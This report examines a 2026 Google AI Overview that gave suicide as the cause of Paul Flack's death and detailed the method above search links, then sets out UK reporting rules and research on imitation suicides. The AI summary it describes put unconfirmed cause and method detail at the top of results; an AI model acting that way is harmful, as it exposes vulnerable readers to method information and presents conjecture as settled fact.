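# Google AI Overviews and the death of Caroline Flack's brother

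## What Google showed after Paul Flack's death, and who objected

At the end of June 2026, Google answered the search "Caroline Flack brother" with an AI Overview that stated how Paul Flack had reportedly taken his own life. AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that Google places above the links on many results pages. Paul, a 55-year-old graphic designer, was the older brother of the television presenter Caroline Flack, who had died by suicide six years earlier. A search specialist at a newspaper group complained publicly about the result. The trade paper Press Gazette repeated the search and got much the same result, and the mental health charity Mind criticised both the summaries and some of the press. Anyone in the UK who is struggling can call Samaritans free, at any hour, on 116 123.

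Caroline Flack presented the ITV dating show *Love Island* and won the 2014 series of *Strictly Come Dancing*. According to LBC's *Caroline Flack found dead at the age of 40*, she left *Love Island* at the end of 2019, after an assault charge that she denied. She died on 15 February 2020, before the trial. That August a coroner concluded that her death was suicide, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Bilal Rawat appears for the Crown Prosecution Service at inquest* (2020). Her death also started an argument about how the tabloids had treated her, and KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported on a petition for a "Caroline's Law", which would have created a new criminal offence for the British media. Her family took up suicide prevention, and in 2024 Paul Flack helped to unveil a suicide prevention bench in her memory.

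An AI Overview is supposed to summarize search results. Two weeks before the Flack searches, Mehta (2026) complained in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* that some overviews contained friendly remarks instead of a plain summary. The reader sees the opening lines first and can press "show more" for the rest. The overview cites the web pages behind it, but a reader can read the answer without opening them.

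### The death and the first reports

Paul Flack died in hospital in Norwich on the night of 21 June 2026. Norfolk Police told reporters that they were treating the death as "unexplained at this time", did not believe the circumstances were suspicious, and would prepare a file for the coroner. These details come from STV News' *Caroline Flack's brother found dead aged 55*, which does not name a method and ends with contact details for four support services.

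In England and Wales, a coroner establishes how someone died at a public hearing called an inquest. Where the death may have been a suicide, the coroner must also decide whether the person intended to die, which can be hard. *Suicide and the inference of intent* (Badenoch, 2026) discusses a High Court judgment from the same year that gave coroners guidance on when they may infer this intent. A pathologist can supply a provisional medical cause of death within days, but it doesn't establish whether the person intended to die.

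The inquest into Paul Flack's death opened on Monday 29 June, according to Ground News' *Caroline Flack's Brother Paul Dead at 55*, a digest of other outlets' stories. A post-mortem examination had given a provisional cause of death. The area coroner, Yvonne Blake, said further enquiries were necessary and adjourned the hearing until 23 October.

News of the death spread on Tuesday 30 June, nine days after it happened. The Tab, a student and youth site, had published a story by 2.22 that afternoon. The Irish Examiner's *Brother of Caroline Flack dies aged 55, six years after sister's death* (2026) followed about an hour later, and Ground News eventually gathered 56 articles. The coverage available for Google to summarise already ranged from careful to plainly overstated. In *Caroline Flack's brother Paul has tragically been found dead*, Soen (2026) wrote for The Tab that he had "reportedly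 died by suicide". TMZ's *Late 'Love Island' Host Caroline Flack's Brother Paul Dies By Suicide* (2026) said the police had "ruled" the death a suicide. That is hard to reconcile with the police's own word, "unexplained", and police in England cannot make such a finding.

### Two searches

Nicola Agius is SEO and Discover director at Reach, which publishes the Daily Mirror and the Daily Star. SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the work of getting pages to rank well in search results, and Discover is Google's feed of suggested articles. On the Tuesday night, hours after the first stories, she saw an Instagram post about the death of Caroline Flack's brother and searched for "Caroline Flack brother" to check whether it was true. She described the result on LinkedIn, and *Google AI Overviews give 'incredibly worrying' prominence to suicide method* (Tobitt, 2026) reported her account in Press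 Gazette on 2 July.

Agius wanted to know whether a man had died. The AI Overview confirmed it and, by her account, gave suicide as the cause at the very top. It also included the location, the exact method and the specific effect of that method on his body. The rest of the summary was divided into sections with subheadings, one of which covered how he was found. Agius objected that this went against the media guidelines of charities such as Samaritans, and asked Google to "think twice about how your AI handles sensitive subjects".

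She wrote in her post that the cause of death appeared at the top, but she was less exact about where the method appeared. Press Gazette searched for the same three words on the morning of Thursday 2 July and got what Tobitt calls a similar AI Overview. Its first two paragraphs, above the links to publishers, stated the method. Pressing "show more" revealed more text, and the first line of it repeated the method and added detail.

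There is little reason to doubt the description, although Agius makes her living from search traffic and Press Gazette is written for the newspaper industry. Newspaper groups have a commercial grievance against AI Overviews, which can satisfy readers who would otherwise have clicked through to a story. But Tobitt checked the LinkedIn post by running the search again a day and a half later, and described even more exactly where method detail (any information about how a person took their own life) appeared. This makes it unlikely that the result was a one-off on one person's screen.

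Tobitt writes that searches "over the past two days" had produced the method in the summary's first section, but the article describes results only from the Tuesday night and the Thursday morning. Nobody recorded when the summary first appeared, what it contained on the Wednesday, or when it changed or disappeared. There is also no public count of the people who saw it, though Google could presumably produce one. The summaries seen on those two occasions were similar but not identical, so other people who typed the same words may have received a milder or worse version.

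It is also unclear how far the problem extended beyond that one query. Tobitt mentions in passing "an AI Overview on the cause of death", which may have been the same summary or the answer to a more specific search. The difference matters a little because someone searching "Caroline Flack brother" might only want to learn his name, while someone asking how he died has already raised the subject.

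### The newspapers behind the summary

Google's system took the details from publishers' reporting, according to Tobitt, who compares three of the stories involved as they stood on the Thursday morning.

Google cited The Times for both the method and the cause of death, but the linked story contained neither. Tobitt cautiously infers that editors may have removed the details after first publication, in which case the AI Overview was still displaying information that its cited source had withdrawn. The details could also have come from another outlet, with Google attaching the wrong citation. An archived copy of the first version would settle the matter, but Tobitt does not mention one.

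Metro, which Google cited alongside The Times, still had the cause of death in the third paragraph of its story. The Daily Star had the cause and method in the subheading directly below its headline.

Tobitt argues from this comparison that news stories rarely make such details as prominent as some AI summaries have. That holds for The Times and Metro, but less well for the Daily Star, which gave the method in a subheading under the headline. That is about as prominent as a newspaper website can make anything, and readers who opened the story would have seen the method as quickly as those who read Google's summary. The Daily Star also belongs to Reach, Agius's employer. That doesn't weaken her complaint about Google, and nothing suggests that she had any part in the paper's wording, but the contrast between publishers' care and Google's carelessness was less clear than the headline implied.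 Still, the Daily Star's subheading reached people who had opened a story about the death, while the AI Overview appeared to anyone who typed the three words.

Tobitt says Google's display breached the reporting guidelines of Samaritans and Mind, and that these guidelines are included in the Editors' Code, the rules for newspapers and magazines that belong to the press regulator IPSO. The three documents may not all forbid the same thing. Mind was the only charity that commented on the case itself. The article cites Samaritans only through its published guidance.

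### Mind's statement

Lois Sparkes, Mind's head of safeguarding, said in a statement to Press Gazette that it was "incredibly worrying – and disappointing" to see references to suicide methods in "some press coverage and AI overviews". The headline applied "incredibly worrying" only to the prominence that Google gave to the method, but Sparkes was also criticising the press.

Sparkes then says that such references depart from the guidance of both charities, "not least because the full inquest is not until October". Sparkes is objecting to the timing as well as the content, because both newspapers and summaries reported a method before a coroner had established the circumstances.

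Sparkes also warns that people can find the summaries "incredibly triggering" when the information is so prominent, and that in some instances there is "little signposting to mental health support". These comments are general and do not establish what appeared on the page in this case. Neither Agius nor Tobitt records whether a helpline appeared in or near the AI Overview, so the criticism about signposting is supported by less evidence than the criticism about method.

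Sparkes's broadest criticism is that AI Overviews "give an illusion of definitiveness" and make sensitive, nuanced matters look like settled fact. The Flack case offers fair support for this. According to Agius, the summary stated that Flack had died by suicide when the police were calling the death unexplained and the coroner had asked for more enquiries. The exact text is not on record, so it may have included a qualifier such as "reportedly". Human-written coverage had the same fault. TMZ had gone further than the police, and Tobitt's own article refers to "his suicide" without qualification.

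Sparkes argues in the statement that if AI Overviews cover news, regulators must hold them to the standards of traditional media, which they do not do now. Sparkes also says the companies that profit from the summaries should put more resources into keeping out harmful information and making the rest accurate and consistent with the reporting guidance. Sparkes considers the companies' safeguards inadequate for the scale of their businesses and says the public needs "more accountability". Evidence from one search term can illustrate these policy demands, but it does not show how often such summaries go wrong.

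### Google, IPSO and the inquest

Tobitt's article ends with a note that Press Gazette had asked Google for comment. News searches found no later reply from the company or announcement that it had corrected this summary or changed its handling of similar searches. Google may have had no rule against giving details of the method in such an answer, or it may have had one that failed. It may also have changed the summary soon afterwards without announcing it.

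The article mentions no complaint to IPSO about the newspapers' stories or Google's use of them. Agius appealed directly to Google on a social network, and Mind made its criticism through the trade press.

The inquest was due to resume on 23 October 2026. News searches find no report of its result or confirmation that the hearing took place that day. Any conclusion should appear in Norfolk County Council's *Coroners Inquest*, a public register of cases, hearing dates and coroners' findings. Until a finding is known, Paul Flack's death remains a reported suicide.

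## Naming a suicide method and giving excessive detail: what the reporting rules say

Tobitt wrote that Google's summary breached the guidelines of Samaritans and Mind, "which are also included in the UK Editors' Code". This is largely right about the charities' guidelines but largely wrong about the Code. The charities ask journalists not to name a suicide method at all, while the Code usually lets newspapers name it and restricts only excessive detail, meaning information that a report doesn't need and that could help someone copy the act. The main complaint about Google was how high on the page the method appeared, and the Code has no rule about that.

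### What Samaritans and Mind ask of journalists

Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* dates from June 2026, the month Paul Flack died. The first of its ten main points is "Avoid reporting methods of suicide in articles", particularly in headlines. Samaritans makes no exception for short or neutral mentions. It reasons that simply naming a method can remind readers of it and make it seem more effective, especially when the name is prominent.

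Tobitt quotes Mind as saying, "It's important to avoid mentioning specific suicide methods or locations." Mind's advice on locations is broader than that of Samaritans, which is mainly concerned with public places. Samaritans asks journalists to leave out details of a public place where someone died, and not to describe it as known for suicides, because publicity can draw other people there. It has no similar advice about private homes, though a description of a room can easily reveal the method.

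Samaritans asks editors to keep stories about suicide off the front page and away from the top of a breaking news feed, and to check whether a headline or sub-headline includes the method.

Samaritans gives a separate warning about inquests. A coroner needs explicit evidence about the method to reach a conclusion, and police officers and paramedics may describe what they saw in graphic terms. Samaritans considers much of this evidence unsuitable for a general audience, even though it is heard in public. It also asks journalists to tell readers where to find help, for example by printing a helpline number, and to mention that suicide is preventable.

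Samaritans calls its guidelines "advisory" and adds that they are "in no way intended to limit press freedom". The charity trains journalists and answers their questions, but it can't rule against a newspaper or order a correction. "Breach" is therefore a strong word for an editor ignoring the guidelines, although most people would use it.

The advice on naming a method has not tightened recently. Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2020), in an Irish printing from that December, has the same wording for the first point. It also explains that the advice covers common methods as well as unusual ones. Samaritans believes that mentioning a familiar method can keep it in people's minds and reinforce the idea that it is lethal or easily available.

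Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2013) described naming a common method in the text of a story as "acceptable", but told journalists to keep the method out of headlines and leave out the details of how the person had carried it out. Samaritans tightened this advice at some point between 2013 and 2020. The 2013 advice is very close to today's Editors' Code, so someone who remembered it could reasonably believe that Samaritans and the Code still agree.

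### Clause 5 of the Editors' Code

Clause 5 of the Editors' Code of Practice requires editors to take care to avoid "excessive detail of the method used", to prevent "simulative acts", the Code's term for copying. They must also take into account the media's right to report legal proceedings. The current text took effect on 1 January 2025 (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026).

The rule is twenty years old. Press Gazette's *New code ruling aims to prevent copycat suicides* (2006) reports that the committee added it after submissions from Samaritans and others, following a controversy over newspaper photographs of a woman's death in London. That first version already used the phrase "excessive detail", but it sat among the rules on intrusion into grief or shock. In 2016 it became a separate clause. HoldtheFrontPage, a news site for regional journalists, printed the new wording when the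 committee announced it, and it included the purpose of preventing imitation. This shifted the emphasis a little, from protecting the family towards protecting other people who read the story.

The rule is a single sentence that leaves a lot to interpretation, and the official handbook gives some guidance. According to the Editors' Codebook's *Reporting suicide*, it may be relevant to report the method by which someone died, but further details are likely to be excessive. Nearly all the handbook's examples are practical details that could help someone do the same thing, and readers can understand what happened without them.

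IPSO's *Reporting on suicide* (2023) advises editors to consider whether a detail is "necessary to explain the events" in the story. IPSO concedes that research can't quantify the risk from each detail. Editors have to judge what is excessive in context, and IPSO's Complaints Committee makes its own judgment if someone complains.

An editor has two possible defences. The first is the right to report legal proceedings, which include inquests. The inquest into Paul Flack's death had already opened, so a newspaper that took the provisional cause of death from that hearing could claim this protection. Mind's objection about timing is a good reason for restraint, but it wouldn't defeat the defence, because the opening was a public hearing. Clause 5 still applies to stories published before the coroner reaches a conclusion. In IPSO's *12063-22 The family of Matthew Lavin v lancs.live* (2023), the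 committee considered a report on the opening of an inquest under that clause and found no breach.

The second defence is the public interest, which under the Code includes exposing crime, protecting public health and contributing to public debate. The editor must show that they reasonably believed publication would serve the public interest and be proportionate to it, and must explain how they reached that decision at the time. This defence seems hard to support in the Flack case, because the police did not think the circumstances were suspicious and readers did not need to know the method to protect themselves.

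### Where IPSO has drawn the line

In 2018 two local newspapers reported on the inquest into the death of a woman who had used a little-known method. Both named the method, and the Northampton Chronicle & Echo also printed several practical details about it. The woman's sister-in-law complained about the first report, in the Chronicle & Echo, saying that its detail made the method easy to understand and that such information was hard to find online. IPSO upheld the complaint in *Dayman v Northampton Chronicle & Echo* because the article would help someone to copy the method. The method's rarity made this worse, since the article could introduce it to people who had never heard of it.

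The Gloucestershire Echo's report named the method and included a laboratory finding from the evidence, but gave none of the practical information. IPSO found no breach in *Dayman v Gloucestershire Echo*. Press Gazette's *Northampton Chronicle and Echo rapped by IPSO over excessive detail in report* says the regulator did not regard the name as "excessive detail". Both cases involved the same death, inquest and method, so the practical information must account for the different results.

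IPSO took the same approach in *Coates v bucksfreepress.co.uk* (2020). The complainant objected that an inquest report had named an emerging method. The publication said it had to name the method to record the cause of death accurately, and pointed to the details it had left out. IPSO found no breach, again because the article lacked practical information.

A reasonable objection to IPSO's distinction, particularly for unusual methods, is that readers who have a name can look up the rest. Samaritans made this point in 2020, when it warned that reports of unusual methods may drive people to research them online. The distinction makes more sense in print than on a search engine, where someone who reads the name can immediately search for it.

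The amount of detail is not decisive either. In *Jones v The Forester*, IPSO ruled against a weekly newspaper in Gloucestershire over a single physical detail in an inquest report. The newspaper argued that a full account would dispel local rumours about how the man had died. IPSO accepted that inquest reports are in the public interest but, as HoldtheFrontPage reported, found that the newspaper had not justified including that detail.

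Other newspapers have had better reasons for publishing such details. The Editors' Codebook describes *Hartley v Lancaster Guardian*, in which IPSO allowed a similar detail because the coroner had relied on it in concluding that the man meant to die. In *Smyth v Oxford Mail*, the details helped to explain why some of the evidence raised a question about whether someone else was involved. Whether a detail is excessive can therefore depend on whether readers would miss something important about the inquest without it.

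The rules are less settled on when a location counts as excessive detail. In *Young v Teesside Live*, a mother complained about an inquest report that named and described the public place where her daughter had died, and explained how her daughter had reached it. The publication argued that a location was not a detail of the method, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *Teen's suicide location did not constitute excessive detail, watchdog rules*. IPSO decided that a location might be a detail of the method, but ruled for the publication because this report had not given an excessive amount. IPSO's guidance now cites the ruling and lists a specific location among the potentially excessive details, so editors know that a location may count, but not when it becomes excessive.

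### Samaritans' attempt to change the Code

During a regular review of the Code in 2023, Samaritans asked the committee that writes it to remove or replace the word "excessive". The charity also wanted the Code to encourage signposting (telling readers where to find help) and to address the greater risk of imitation after celebrity deaths. Samaritans would have had little reason to ask for these changes if the Code already included the guidelines.

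The Editors' Code of Practice Committee kept the word. Its *2023 Editors' Code of Practice Review Report* argued that training and contact with Samaritans had already improved coverage "without restricting the right to report important stories". The committee instead added more advice to the Codebook, which also links to Samaritans' guidelines. Tobitt may have had those guidelines in mind, but the Codebook describes them as "not binding".

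Clause 5 has not changed since. IPSO's *Editors' Code clause on children updated* (2025) shows that the January 2025 amendment concerned children. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026) began another review in January 2026 and accepted submissions until 10 April. Searches turn up no outcome so far.

### Prominence and signposting

In 2020 Samaritans updated its guidelines and asked editors not to put suicides on the front page. IPSO circulated the document, but its spokeswoman said in HoldtheFrontPage's *'Don't splash on suicides', mental health charity urges editors* that "there are no Code requirements around prominence." She still encouraged journalists to consider Samaritans' view when making their own decisions.

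Clause 5 concerns what a newspaper prints about the method, wherever the information appears. The Code uses the phrase "due prominence" elsewhere, for corrections and rulings against a newspaper. However, the Editors' Codebook recommends care with headlines and push notifications, and IPSO advises editors to consider how they will publish information about a method, particularly online.

A family might have more success complaining under Clause 4, which requires newspapers to handle publication sensitively in cases of grief or shock. IPSO might consider a crude display of the method insensitive. But the clause is meant to protect the bereaved, while Agius and Mind were worried about anyone who might run the search.

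Including contact details for support organisations is also voluntary. IPSO tells editors that they may find it helpful to do so, but lists this among the issues that "do not engage with the Code", so a newspaper could omit the details from every story about suicide without breaking Clause 5.

### The AI Overview, element by element

The table applies the two sets of rules to the summary that Agius and Tobitt described, as if a newspaper had published it.

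| Element | Charities' guidelines | Editors' Code |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide as the cause | No objection to the words "died by suicide" | No breach of Clause 5; possible accuracy problem |
| Name of the method | Clear departure | Probably acceptable |
| Effect on the body | Departure | Doubtful; depends on the wording |
| Location | Departure from Mind's advice; doubtful under Samaritans' | Probably acceptable |
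| Discovery | Departure if it gives away the method | Doubtful; possible intrusion into grief |
| Position at the top | Departure in spirit | No rule |
| Signposting | Departure if there was none, which nobody recorded | No rule |

Neither charity wants journalists to hide the fact that a death was a suicide. The difficulty with the AI Overview is that it gave suicide as the cause before a coroner had decided. Clause 1 of the Code requires newspapers to take care over accuracy and distinguish conjecture from fact, but they don't always have to wait for the inquest. HoldtheFrontPage's *Dead man's mum loses complaint over daily's reporting of death as suicide* covers a Yorkshire Post story that described a death as suicide before any inquest. IPSO rejected the mother's complaint because the newspaper had taken appropriate steps to corroborate what the man's partner had told it. A summary that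 only repeats other outlets would have a weaker defence.

On method, the case for a breach is strongest under the charities' guidelines and surprisingly weak under the Code. IPSO has twice let newspapers name a little-known method. But Agius's phrase "exact method" could mean the name alone or something more specific, and the text behind the "show more" button added detail. If that detail included practical particulars, a newspaper that printed it would probably have breached Clause 5. Whether it did can't be settled without the wording.

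**Bodily effect.** Samaritans treats a description of what a method did to someone's body as more information about the method. The charity also warns journalists never to describe a method as quick, painless or effective, and an account of its bodily effect could come close to that. The nearest precedent under the Code is probably the laboratory finding in the Gloucestershire Echo, which IPSO allowed. A medical effect usually gives a reader little practical help. But the Editors' Codebook extends the spirit of Clause 5 to articles that suggest a method is quick, easy or painless, so a badly worded description might still be a breach.

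Agius did not repeat the location that the summary gave. Tobitt's article refers to a private home, whereas Samaritans is mainly concerned about drawing people to a public site. The passage Tobitt quotes from Mind's advice is not limited to public sites. In the Teesside case, IPSO accepted the naming and description of a public place, so it would be unlikely to object to a general reference to someone's home.

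Samaritans warns journalists about graphic accounts from witnesses and emergency workers, which can reveal a method even when the writer doesn't name it. Under Clause 5, the question would again be whether the "Discovery" section of the search summary contained excessive detail. The family might have a separate complaint under Clause 4, because IPSO has made clear that gratuitous detail can intrude on grief. IPSO tends to accept factual reports of what an inquest heard, but a search summary section with that subheading is harder to defend as court reporting.

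Samaritans' guidelines contain no rule about search engines. Their advice on placement is for editors who choose what goes on a front page or at the top of a news feed. A search result is a little different, since the reader has asked for something. But neither Agius nor Tobitt had asked how Paul Flack died, and in Tobitt's search the method appeared above every link, much like a headline. Samaritans singles out headlines as the worst place to name a method, so the comparison seems fair.

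### Google and the newspapers

Google could not have breached the Code in any case, because the Code binds only publishers that have signed a contract with IPSO, and AI Overviews are outside that system. The Samaritans guidelines are voluntary and were written for journalists and programme makers. Tobitt could accurately say that Google displayed something that two charities ask the media not to publish.

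The Code does matter for the newspapers. Tobitt found the method in a subheading of the Daily Star's story, and Samaritans specifically asks editors to check subheadings for it. The subheading would probably comply with Clause 5 if it only named the method, because IPSO has no rule on prominence and the provisional cause of death had come up in connection with an inquest. IPSO has accepted complaints from people outside the family, so a charity could ask it to rule on a story like this, but the charity would probably lose, given past rulings.

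## What research shows about imitation after suicides are reported

Samaritans and the Editors' Code restrict details of suicide methods to reduce the risk that vulnerable readers will copy them. The evidence that reporting leads to imitation is fairly strong for celebrity suicides reported nationwide. It is weaker for everyday reports of suicide, and there seems to be none for AI summaries.

The imitation effect is a rise in suicides after the media report a suicide. Researchers also call it the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, whose suicide some readers were thought to have copied. The protective effect is a fall in suicides linked to stories of people coming through a crisis. It is also called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to take his own life until three boys talk him out of it.

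Domaradzki (2021) recounts in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* that the sociologist Émile Durkheim thought in 1897 that imitation was too rare to change a country's suicide rate, and that banning newspaper stories about suicide would be useless. In 1974 the American sociologist David Phillips found that suicides rose after the New York Times published stories about suicide, and more research followed.

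### Why a report might lead to imitation

Two of the explanations researchers usually give for imitation are identification and normalisation. In identification, a reader feels close to the person who died, perhaps because they share an age, a sex or a kind of trouble, or because the reader admires them. Celebrities have many admirers, so many people may identify with them. In normalisation, heavy coverage makes suicide seem an accepted way of dealing with difficulties.

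The third explanation, which psychologists call "cognitive availability", is that a report brings a particular method more readily to mind. Someone already thinking about suicide may then be more likely to choose that method. The complaint about Google depends mostly on this explanation. Leaving out the method would remove at most part of the risk, because identification and normalisation could still occur if a summary said only that someone had died by suicide.

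### The 2020 meta-analysis

The main figures come from *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (BMJ, 2020), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues reviewed 31 studies from Asia, Europe, North America and Australia. Each compared the number of suicides before and after media reports of real suicides, over no more than two months. Twenty used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier pattern forward and compares it with what happened. The other 11 made simpler before-and-after comparisons.

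Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues rated 20 of the 31 studies at moderate risk of bias and 11 at serious risk, mainly because something other than the coverage might have changed the number of deaths. They used only the 20 moderate-risk studies for their three main results.

| Subject of the reports | Deaths counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
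| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| Suicide in general | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) for each extra article | 1 day |

A rate ratio of 1 means no change, and 1.13 means a rise of 13%. The confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Both celebrity results are clearly above 1, while the result for general reporting is compatible with a small rise, a small fall or no change.

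The 1.002 is the change for a single additional article, whereas the 1.13 covers everything the media published about a celebrity's death, so the smaller figure doesn't prove that ordinary reporting is harmless. If each article multiplied the suicide rate by 1.002, fifty extra articles would raise it by about 10%. The ends of the interval give a range from a 14% fall to a 49% rise. Four of the five studies came from Taiwan or Hong Kong. The studies mixed all kinds of stories, possibly including some that protect people, so harmful and helpful reports could have cancelled each other out.

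The celebrity results varied widely between studies. Suicides rose by 17% after the suicides of entertainers and by 8% after those of other celebrities, which fits the idea that people identify more with entertainers. There was also some sign of publication bias. Studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, which would make the 13% estimate too high. Adding the weaker studies lowered the estimate to 10%, as did removing two of the three studies about the actor Robin Williams. The size of the rise is therefore somewhat uncertain, but a rise remained after each of these checks.

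The 30% figure shows that people who died by suicide in the weeks after a celebrity's suicide were more likely than usual to have used the same method. That is hard to explain unless some of them had learned what the method was. But the figure does not measure the harm done by naming a method. To measure that, researchers would have to compare celebrity deaths where the media named the method with similar deaths where they left it out. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had no such comparison, and none of their studies graded the coverage against reporting guidelines.

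### The ratios as numbers of deaths

Suppose a country normally has 1,000 suicides in four weeks, 200 of them by a certain method, and a celebrity then dies by that method. If suicides rose by 13% over the next four weeks, there would be 130 additional deaths. If suicides by that method rose by 30%, they would account for 60 of the additional deaths. The other 70 would be by other methods, which could have risen because of identification or normalisation.

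The two percentages differ partly because they have different starting points. Sixty additional deaths are 30% of 200 but only 6% of 1,000. People may also switch. If 60 people who would have died anyway used the celebrity's method instead of another, deaths by that method would still rise by 30%, and the total would stay at 1,000. A rise in one method is therefore not enough to prove that the coverage cost any lives, and researchers need to look at the total as well. (The two BMJ ratios come from overlapping but different sets of studies, so the subtraction in this example is only an illustration.)

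In the UK, an average of 542 people a month died by suicide in 2018, so a 13% rise would mean about 70 more deaths, according to the University of Bristol press release *Suicide and the media* (2020).

### After Robin Williams's death

The American actor and comedian Robin Williams died by suicide in August 2014. In *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* (2018), Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes used monthly US figures going back to 1999 to forecast 16,849 suicides from August to December 2014. There were 18,690, an excess of 1,841. They report this as a 9.85% increase, which is the excess as a share of the suicides that occurred. Measured the usual way, as a share of the forecast, the increase was 10.9%.

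Deaths by the method Williams had used were 32.3% above the forecast, and deaths by all other methods combined were 3.1% above it. Because deaths by other methods did not fall, people switching methods can't alone explain the rise. The monthly totals stayed near the top of the forecast range throughout 2015, although imitation should fade over time. A general increase in American suicides may therefore account for some of the excess, but the same model had predicted the last months of 2013 well.

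Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, made a similar forecast for the same five months but got a different result. They expected 1,949 suicides and counted 2,051, 5% more but within the range that chance could produce. Studies in Canada and Australia had found increases of about 10%.

British people may have been less attached to Williams than people in the US and Canada were. As a rough test, Pitman and colleagues compared box office takings for his film *Mrs Doubtfire*, which were $0.84 per person there and $0.55 in the UK. They also consider whether middle-aged men had better support in Britain or whether British newspapers were more restrained. All three explanations remain guesses. Nobody had systematically checked the quality of the newspaper coverage, and other British journalists had strongly criticised it at the time.

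The result also conflicts less with the US finding than it seems to, because England and Wales have far fewer suicides, which makes a moderate rise harder to detect. The forecast range for October 2014 was 355 to 435 suicides, wide enough to hide a rise of about 10% in a single month. The actual number, 457, was above the range, but the previous October had a similar peak. Pitman and colleagues did not separate deaths by method, though they thought it implausible that a fall in suicides by other methods had hidden a rise in suicides by the method Williams used. They warn against concluding that people in England and Wales are immune to imitation.

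### Thirteen celebrities in South Korea

Monthly figures can't show whether deaths rose before or after a story broke. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, used daily figures for South Korea from 2005 to 2018, covering almost 190,000 suicides. They chose 13 celebrity suicides that had each produced more than 300 online news articles, and controlled for season, weather, the stock market, unemployment and divorce.

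Suicides rose by 16.4% within a day of the reports, about six more deaths than the daily average of 37. This increase is statistically significant only at the 10% level, weaker than the usual 5% standard, but the evidence for the following days is firmer. The rise reached 28.8% on the fourth day and averaged 19.3% over ten days and 14.1% over 40. The increase was larger among women than men, and larger among people under 30 than in the population as a whole.

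Ha and Yang also looked at ten prominent people who had died from illness or accidents, and found no rise in suicides afterwards. This suggests that grief for a famous person does not explain the whole effect. They also found no rise when they repeated the analysis with the celebrity suicides dated 30, 60 or 90 days later than they happened.

More heavily reported deaths preceded larger and longer rises in suicides. *Suicide and the news and information media* (2018), a critical review, lists such a dose-response pattern as one criterion for judging whether an association is causal. The pattern is only suggestive here, because the celebrities with the most coverage were probably also the ones people cared about most.

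The South Korean average over 40 days, the US increase after Williams's death and the BMJ estimate are all between 11% and 14%. In both countries, deaths by the celebrity's method rose much more than total suicides. Sinyor, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide mortality in the United States*, found the same pattern, with smaller increases, after the suicides of the designer Kate Spade and the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain. Total suicides were 4.8% higher than expected and deaths by the same method were 14.5% higher, while suicides by other methods did not rise significantly.

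The effect sizes are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because the studies cover different time periods, and an effect that peaks after four days will look smaller when averaged over five months. South Korea also had the highest suicide rate in the OECD, and Ha and Yang chose deaths that received a lot of coverage, so their 16.4% figure is a poor guide to what would happen in Britain after the death of someone less famous.

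### Later reviews and critics

Counting studies gives a less settled picture than the BMJ ratios. Domaradzki sorted 98 original studies of news and fiction and found that 69 reported imitation, 16 reported none, nine had mixed results and four reported a protective effect. In an earlier count, from 2005, the sociologist Steven Stack found imitation in only 36% of the studies of real suicides he examined. Such counts give a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect.

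Some criticism that people apply to news is about fiction. In *Media portrayals and public health implications for suicide and other behaviors*, VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen call the evidence "mixed" and quote a meta-analysis that could not support the claim that fictional suicides cause imitation. The BMJ analysis excluded fiction.

A 2026 meta-analysis by Gavan and colleagues examined whether suicidal behaviour spreads between friends and peers. According to *Can You 'Catch' Suicide?*, a review of the paper on the National Elf Service's mental health research blog, people exposed to suicidal behaviour among friends or peers had 2.77 times the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but no higher risk of dying by suicide. Only seven of the studies were of good quality. Gavan and colleagues excluded studies that covered only media exposure, so their result neither confirms nor undermines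 the BMJ figures. Searches found no newer meta-analysis that replaces those figures, and the *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare*, from June 2026, still cites the 13% and 30%.

Scientists can ethically run experiments on the protective effect. In *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (2022), Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues combined randomised trials in which some people read or watched a story of recovery and others saw something unrelated to suicide. Among people with some vulnerability, the stories slightly reduced suicidal thoughts, by 0.22 of a standard deviation, for up to four weeks. The trials did not measure deaths, and they found no clear change in people's willingness to seek help. They tested only stories about someone's recovery, so the result can't be assumed to apply to a factual notice of a death with a helpline number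 underneath.

### What carries over to Paul Flack and Google

The research doesn't cover anyone quite like Paul Flack, whom most readers knew only as Caroline Flack's brother. Some of the celebrities in the BMJ analysis were regional politicians whom few people would have recognised, but they had held public positions. His death also probably received much less coverage than the South Korean cases. Ground News listed 56 articles, compared with 339 about the least reported of the 13 celebrities, though the two counts come from different services and aren't strictly comparable.

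On the other hand, the headlines named his sister, who was the kind of entertainer associated with the largest effects. People who had identified with her might plausibly react strongly to another death in her family, but no study in the BMJ analysis covered the relatives of celebrities.

David Gunnell, who co-wrote an editorial on the BMJ paper, said in the University of Bristol press release that visits to Wikipedia's page about the method Caroline Flack used rose sixfold on the day the details came out. Most of the visitors were probably curious, but the rise fits Samaritans' concern that readers who learn of a method will look it up online. Pitman and colleagues called for research into suicides after her death, particularly among women of her age and younger.

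The studies also compare a whole country before and after a wave of newspaper, television and online coverage, so they don't measure the effect of a single search result, and the 13% can't be meaningfully divided among individual reports. An AI Overview would add to the harm only if it reached people who would otherwise have missed the method, or made more of an impression on readers than the newspapers did. *Are News Reports of Suicide Contagious?* came closer to the individual audience by examining local news in six US cities during 1993. It linked local television news to more suicides among people under 25, but it still counted deaths by city.

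The effect of a single AI Overview would be too small to detect in national statistics. The forecast range for suicides in England and Wales in October 2014 was 80 deaths wide, so the monthly total would still look normal if an Overview contributed to one death, or even five. The absence of a visible rise after the Flack searches would therefore be very weak evidence that the Overview did no harm.

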